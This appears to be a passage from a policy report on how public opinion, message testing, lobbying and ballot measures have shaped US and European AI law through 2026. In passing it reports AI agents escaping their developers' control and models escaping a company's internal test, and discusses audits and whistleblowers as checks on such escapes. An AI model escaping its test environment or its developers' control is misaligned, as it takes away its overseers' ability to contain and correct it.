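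Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction has little effect on people's priorities, according to a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of voters held this belief and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters held the belief without ranking AI that high, only about 2% did both. AI was therefore a top issue for roughly 7% of those who expected extinction and roughly 5% of everyone else, a small gap even though rounding makes both figures imprecise. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives.

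Britons, like Americans, seldom think of AI unless a pollster brings it up. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Britons to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, an estimated 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. A campaigner who opens with extinction is therefore competing for attention with older fears, as well as with everyday concerns such as grocery prices.

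The kind of catastrophe matters too. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. The poll followed a summer of news about agents that had escaped their developers' control. The result fits the message test, in which weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, and suggests that people find a catastrophe easier to take seriously when someone causes it deliberately.

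Extinction framing may also be losing its cross-party appeal. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about that outcome rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. *Politico*'s poll found a smaller gap, with 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk. Messages about control might appeal to more people than messages about survival, since 8 in 10 Americans want AI kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). This is a guess based on a single poll question, and a message test could easily check it.

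### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics object to extinction framing because they think it distracts from the damage AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends public discussion of the larger risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less worried about the harms AI causes now. In three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe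 made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Fabrizio Gilardi said that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

Campaigners who focus on near-term harms can cite this result, because participants worried more about immediate harms even straight after reading headlines about the end of the world. But campaigners who focus on extinction can cite it too. Participants who read those headlines became more concerned about extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people shut such warnings out.

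The experiments covered what individuals worry about, and a person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a small agency can investigate both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly points out that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

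*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considered whether talk of extinction had drawn political attention away from AI's immediate harms, and found the claim largely unsupported. Attention to those harms had not fallen as talk of extinction spread, and in some cases it had grown. It might have grown faster without the competition, but this cannot be observed. On present evidence, fear of distracting the public is a poor reason to avoid mentioning extinction.

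### Experiments that measured action

A few experiments have tested messages about AI risk instead of only asking people what would move them. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published one in March 2026. In it, 3,467 adults in Britain read about different AI harms, and the researchers scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

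Extinction also came last in Britain, where the method was different, which makes the American result more believable. The rest of the ranking was less consistent. Jobs came first in the United States but only scored in the middle in Britain, and the American test had no environmental theme. An American campaigner who chose jobs because of that test might have done better with power and water, as the votes against data centres in November 2026 also suggest.

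More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, though that overall figure doesn't show which harm prompted the signatures. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may help explain why warnings about extinction did so badly, since they often name no culprit. But the researchers didn't assign anger at random, so people already inclined to sign may have been angrier to begin with.

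Other evidence suggests that the most convincing message may not be the most effective at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies in which people discussed a real petition, on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament, with an AI system. In the first study, a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. The researchers compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and later eight strategies of persuasion. The versions that changed attitudes most did not add the most signatures, and the two effects were uncorrelated. Learning more was associated with a larger change in attitude but not with more signing.

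A conversation is very different from a one-line message, and none of this evidence shows how people would respond to a petition about AI risk. It is still a good reason not to assume that more compelling messages are more useful.

### Whether near-harm campaigns lead to near-harm laws

A message that moves people may still lead them to support the wrong law. A campaign about chatbots and children could end as the campaign against nuclear fallout did, by addressing the visible harm, for example with age limits, without restricting the most capable systems.

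Trippenbach and colleagues reply that anger about a particular harm can produce broader laws, such as those on testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, transparency and whistleblowers. They compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. They also admit that politicians could stop at symbolic measures, or that the industry could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

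The table compares what five measures might do about a chatbot that harms a child and about an incident like the Hugging Face attack, in which models escaped from a company's internal test. A law's reach depends on how legislators write it, so the entries are judgements about typical versions of each measure.

| Measure | Chatbot that harms a child | Model that escapes an internal test |
|---|---|---|
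| Age limits | Keep some children away | No effect |
| Testing before release | Could reveal that a model encourages self-harm | Little effect, because the escape happens before release |
| Independent audits | Could check whether safeguards work | Could check whether the test environment is sealed |
| Legal liability | Lets the family sue | Lets the attacked company sue, but useless after a catastrophe |
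| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report ignored complaints | Lets staff report earlier escapes |

Audits and whistleblower protection help in both cases, so the spillover is possible. Testing before release would miss the escape unless the law also covered models that companies use internally. An angry parent has no reason to ask for that clause, so someone who understands the larger danger has to add it to the bill.

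Concern about jobs is harder to turn into AI safety law than concern about children. The natural responses to unemployment are retraining, benefits and new taxes, none of which makes a dangerous model safer. A demand to slow AI down could serve both workers and safety, but a politician can satisfy workers more easily by promising them money. Job loss, the theme that did best in the American test, may therefore have the weakest connection to the laws that AI safety researchers want.

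Campaigners could avoid part of the problem by opening with the law they want instead of the harm they fear. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A parent, a programmer and someone afraid of extinction can all ask for that for different reasons. But the figure measures concern, and people may still need a vivid reason to call their legislators.

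### Whether campaigners should say what worries them most

Many of the people who would run a near-harm campaign are mainly worried about extinction. In a footnote addressed to readers in AI safety, Trippenbach and colleagues write: "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They conclude that such people are unusual and that the wider public needs a different message. A mother who joined a campaign about chatbots might feel used if she learned that its leaders cared mostly about extinction, even if everything in the leaflets was true.

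Campaigners can choose what to emphasise without lying. A campaigner deceives nobody if they believe that chatbots harm children, support a child safety law for its own sake and answer frankly when asked about extinction. Senator Kefauver used public anger about thalidomide to pass a rule he had drafted for other reasons, but his bill had been public for more than a year. The objection is much stronger against people who exaggerate a harm they privately think is minor, or who hope that supporters won't notice the clause they really want.

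Researchers have less freedom than campaigners to choose their message, because audiences expect them to report what they think. A scientist who considers loss of control the greatest danger, but testifies only about jobs because jobs do better in message tests, misleads legislators about expert opinion. This comes close to what Pielke called stealth advocacy. It is also easy to expose, since most researchers have years of papers and posts online.

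About half of the people in *Politico*'s poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the leaders were marketing their products, *The Express Tribune* reported. Academics who hid their main worry would invite the same suspicion about their motives, even though they have nothing to sell.

The simplest approach is to mention both present harms and extinction. Hoes and Gilardi give some reason to think that a sentence about extinction wouldn't make people care less about children or jobs. It might still discourage some people from signing a petition, and no experiment seems to have tested that. Researchers could show the same petition for independent safety tests to four random groups, adding a paragraph about harm to children, one about loss of control, both or neither. If the version with both got about as many signatures as the one about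 children, campaigners would have little reason to leave out loss of control, the risk that worries them most.

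## Whether public pressure has changed AI law

A message that persuades the public changes policy only if the government responds. Political scientists have studied how often voters get the policies they want, and politicians have made enough decisions on AI since 2024 to show whether AI policy follows the usual pattern.

### When public opinion affects policy

Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) reviewed 30 studies. Public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the relationships the studies measured, and the effect remained when researchers accounted for interest groups. The effect was stronger on salient issues, though only a few studies examined salience.

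Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They compared how well the outcomes matched the views of middle-income people, affluent people and powerful interest groups. Middle-income opinion seemed to matter on its own, but its effect fell to almost nothing once they accounted for the views of the other two groups. When one in five affluent people favoured a change, it happened about 18% of the time, compared with 45% when four in five did.

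Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell which group influences policy. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. Simulations by Bashir (2015) suggested that the original test badly underestimates the influence of average citizens.

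Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the American public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. The 66% who want more regulation of AI therefore can't count on getting it.

Most studies of the relationship between public opinion and policy start from polls, which tend to cover issues already in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* instead started from hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found little or no relationship across them. An AI bill contains many choices that no pollster asks about, such as how much revenue makes a company "large".

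People also have to agree on what they want. The Loop's *Why does public opinion sometimes but not always affect policy making*, which draws on research into education policy, uses the term "loud politics" for cases where the public cares about an issue and most people share a view. It argues that politicians then have to respond. When people care but disagree about the solution, public opinion puts the issue on the agenda, but the governing parties decide what to do. AI was probably closer to the second situation in late 2026. Most Americans wanted more regulation, but few had a settled view on whether a new model should need a licence or only an audit.

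### State laws and the attempt to block them

The table compares five early decisions on AI. AI was a fairly low priority for voters during all five, so the decisions can't show how politicians behave when many voters consider it their top issue.

| Decision | Polls | Salience | Experts | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Depended heavily on wording | Very low | Divided | Large AI companies, investors, some Democrats in Congress | Vetoed |
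| Moratorium on state AI laws, US Congress, 2025 | Most voters against | Low | Several prominent critics | State officials of both parties, child-safety groups | Removed, 99–1 |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Favourable to safety rules | Low | Wrote the report behind it | Some companies and trade groups | Signed after cuts |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Favourable to safety rules | Low | Some prominent supporters | Investors and trade groups | Signed after cuts |
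| AI Act, European Union, 2021–24 | Favourable to careful management | Very low at first, higher by 2023 | Official advisory group | Technology companies, later France, Germany and Italy | Passed |

SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Polls conducted for its supporters found large majorities in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found only 28% in favour after telling respondents that small start-ups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google, Meta and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi.

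California's legislature passed SB 1047 and Governor Newsom vetoed it. He wrote that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, so he evidently thought some law was necessary. But few voters would have punished him for the veto, and he couldn't run for governor again.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the clause was there.

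In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium so that states that regulated AI would lose access to some federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, along with child-safety groups and musicians who wanted to keep laws against AI copies of their voices. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that voters opposed the moratorium by about three to one. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a five-year version at the end of June but abandoned the deal a day later. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

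The opposition was less solid than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once it was certain to lose, and it might have passed if Blackburn had supported it. State officials probably influenced senators more than the polls did, because a senator can't easily ignore her own governor and attorney general. Public opinion helped by making the state officials' position the popular one, but most voters had probably never heard of the clause.

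President Trump revived the idea in December 2025 with an executive order that sought to discourage state AI laws, partly by withholding federal funds. His administration later renewed its call for Congress to override those laws. Two Democratic senators proposed repealing the order, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from the office of Sen. Chris Murphy.

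Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote. Under Cruz's version of the moratorium, California would have risked losing broadband money by enforcing it. SB 53 drew on expert advice, and it met less resistance than SB 1047 because it mainly required companies to disclose what they were doing. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated for six months and had much of the text replaced with language from California's law. She signed it that December, days after Trump's order. The final version dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California's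 law.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a bill on transparency for the largest AI models, in spring 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

In California and New York, popular support seems to have made it easier to pass AI laws, but it did little to protect the strictest parts, which legislators and governors removed in negotiations that few voters followed.

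### How Europe passed a law before AI was a mass issue

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. Few Europeans were demanding it. In a 2017 Eurobarometer survey, 88% had agreed that robots and AI need careful management, but the issue had little salience. Officials wanted one set of rules for the whole European market, and an advisory group of 52 experts had already drawn up ethical guidelines.

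The first draft of the EU's AI Act contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. In 2023 the EU "scrambled to modify" it to cover generative AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Late that year France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves, partly to help European companies catch up. Negotiators still agreed on binding duties, with the heaviest ones for the most capable models. The European Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

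Mass pressure was clearly not necessary here. The Commission has the sole right to propose most EU laws and doesn't face voters directly, so a few officials could start the process years before the public cared. Public attention then helped widen a law that was already in progress. An American president has no equivalent power to introduce a bill in Congress and keep it moving.

Europe's AI law may be easier to weaken because no politician won an election by promising it, so few have a personal interest in defending it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the law's rules on high-risk uses of AI after companies and some governments complained about the burden.

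### Trump's changing position

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to run their own safeguards, accept external audits and have their boards oversee safety, but the accord created no regulator. Semafor reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had started the discussions and circulated language that went into the accord (cited in Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

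In October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Trump's handling of AI has changed more than his view of legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It adds that a law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The president has therefore accepted more oversight than his speeches suggest, as long as he controls it and Congress doesn't write it into law.

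Public pressure probably contributed, since he changed his tone as AI rose quickly among voters' priorities and an election approached. But the Hugging Face attack and the companies' own calls for a slower pace came in the same months. Zuckerberg's part in the accord also suggests that industry kept much control over the response. These gains may not last, because a president can drop a voluntary accord or dissolve a task force without asking Congress.

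### What the AI super PACs achieved

A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The industry-backed Leading the Future wanted light national rules that would override state laws. Its rival, Public First, favored safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic.

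Their biggest fight was over Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Leading the Future helped to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. The group's spending may still have discouraged politicians elsewhere who were thinking of sponsoring a similar law.

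Leading the Future's most expensive competitive race in November was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where two linked groups spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. But Republicans lost many races that year for reasons unrelated to AI, and Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so its results are weak evidence of the appeal of regulation.

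The two big networks also mostly avoided AI in their television and online advertisements, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). A viewer might have learned that a candidate was tough on crime without finding out that an AI investor had paid for the message. Other groups did campaign on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, attacked candidates of both parties in four states over their positions on it.

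Some politicians had already reacted to public anger about data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of new projects as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes, took this as a sign of public resistance but admitted that he hadn't seen their private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so changing position evidently didn't determine whether a governor won.

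### Why data centre votes produced rules so quickly

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Mills reports that they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have supported it. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement for data centres and other projects.

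Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Piqua, Urbana and three other communities banned all data centres. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Democrats and Republicans differed little in the areas that voted for restrictions, according to the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily.

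Residents could easily picture the harm from data centres. Voters worried about electricity costs and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). People who live beside a data centre can object to its noise, its water use or the farmland it replaces without believing any forecast about future AI systems.

A ballot measure also lets people vote on an issue separately, so AI doesn't have to compete with the issues that normally keep it out of elections. If Ruth, the bus driver, lived in one of these Ohio towns, she would still choose her congressman because of grocery prices. But she could vote against data centres on the same ballot without ranking AI above anything else or abandoning her party. Local concern can produce a rule this way even if voters still care more about other issues.

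Finally, the people making the decision could carry it out. A town can limit construction within its boundaries, but it has no practical way to inspect an AI company's internal tests in California. Residents also give up little by saying no. They may lose tax revenue and some jobs, but they can still use AI that runs in a data centre somewhere else.

A safety rule for advanced AI has none of these advantages. Most voters will never see the systems it covers, and a useful law can't be reduced to a yes-or-no question about whether to allow them. The rule also has to pass both chambers of Congress and get past the president, and companies can lobby at every stage.

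Congress moved faster on electricity costs than on AI safety. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, the House passed a bill on data centres' energy costs, which affect voters' monthly electricity bills. It would require state regulators to consider, but not adopt, a standard under which utilities charge data centres the full cost of the new power they need.

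The 40 victories counted in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) include advisory votes, which create no rules, as well as bans, zoning votes and agreements with developers. Rejecting pro-development measures mostly left things as they were. Campaigners and local governments also put these questions on the ballot in places where data centres were already controversial, so the results can't show how a typical American town would vote.

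### The federal bills

Democrats won control of the House and Senate in November, and the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that the Democratic senator Ed Markey was already promising technology executives many subpoenas. But Franzen cautions that the winners were too varied to have a single mandate on AI. Any AI law in the next two years will also need Republican support, because Democrats will have fewer than the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber.

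The main federal proposal changed a great deal during 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

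After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill limited the override of state law to three functions and based developers' obligations on their size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to report incidents and publish transparency reports. A company with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to Capitol Releases.

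The two sponsors made these changes before Coxon resigned and before AI rose sharply among voters' priorities. The Hugging Face attack became public only a week before the bill was introduced, too late to explain most of the changes. Specialists and organised groups seem to have improved the bill through ordinary consultation, the kind of quiet negotiation Anton Leicht recommends.

The pressure became much more public in September, when the advocacy group ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, citing that summer's incidents and whistleblowers. They asked for binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. By early December, Congress had three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

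| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through licensing | Yes |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | Government must approve each advanced model | Government can block dangerous models |
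| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised version released, not law | Just introduced, not law | Discussion draft |

All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, because officials could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep humans in charge of AI research. It would also make developers liable for harm their models autonomously cause to third parties. The commerce secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. By then, the most capable models could be several generations ahead of those legislators had in mind.

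Stronger bills may be harder to pass. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan said they were still talking, and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican sponsor. Companies were also preparing their own proposals, and in October *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Without the leak, outside critics would have had much less chance to object.

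Sponsors of the new bills give researchers some credit. Representative Don Beyer mentions recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The connection is more direct for a smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which responds to the AI employees' July letter on pacing development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill would have a federal centre track the extent to which AI systems do their own research.

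Five days after Coxon's resignation, Senator Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had to heed the experts. He added that he had been hearing about the existential threat "for years". He introduced the MONITOR Act that December, when many more voters were paying attention. Researchers may have alerted him to the risk, while the events of 2026 improved his chances of finding allies.

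### What pressure has blocked and built

Public pressure has so far been more effective at stopping AI policies and projects than at creating new law. It helped to defeat the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, made new federal overrides of state law harder to propose, and stopped data centres in dozens of communities. The binding rules it has helped to create are mostly local limits on data centre construction. Experts and a few legislators shaped the state safety laws at least as much as the public did, and Congress has passed no law on the safety of advanced AI.

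The American legislative process explains part of this. A bill can fail in committee, on the floor of either chamber or on the president's desk, so its opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. This helped the states in 2025, when the companies were asking for a new federal law, but it helps the companies when safety advocates ask for one.

Blocking a bill can still make later laws possible. Congress nearly passed a moratorium that would have made state AI laws unenforceable. Because it failed, California and New York were free to pass laws that defined terms such as "frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk". FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of a federal law used versions of the same definitions. The draft changed some details, such as counting certain incidents before anyone had suffered harm.

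### What it is too early to judge

AI became a fairly prominent national issue only in September 2026, so Congress has had little time to respond. By 4 December, 87 days had passed since Coxon's resignation. The 1962 drug law also took 87 days after the thalidomide story broke, but Senator Kefauver already had a detailed bill. Two of the three main AI proposals appeared as legislative text only in the week of 4 December. So the lack of a federal law by December is weak evidence that public pressure doesn't work.

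The new rules are also untested. State legislatures or courts may overturn some of the local bans, and developers may build a few miles away. Nobody yet knows whether California's disclosure rules have made any AI system safer, or whether the auditors that companies hire to meet the White House deadline will be free to criticise them.

If a federal law passes, it will be hard to say what caused it. The Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and the Democratic victory all came within four months, and each gave politicians a reason to act. Records of how the bills change in 2027 could help separate their effects from one another. If the limits on how fast AI abilities may grow survive while public attention fades, expert advice and organised groups will be the likelier explanation. Public pressure was probably keeping those limits in the bills if legislators drop them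 as soon as voters move on.
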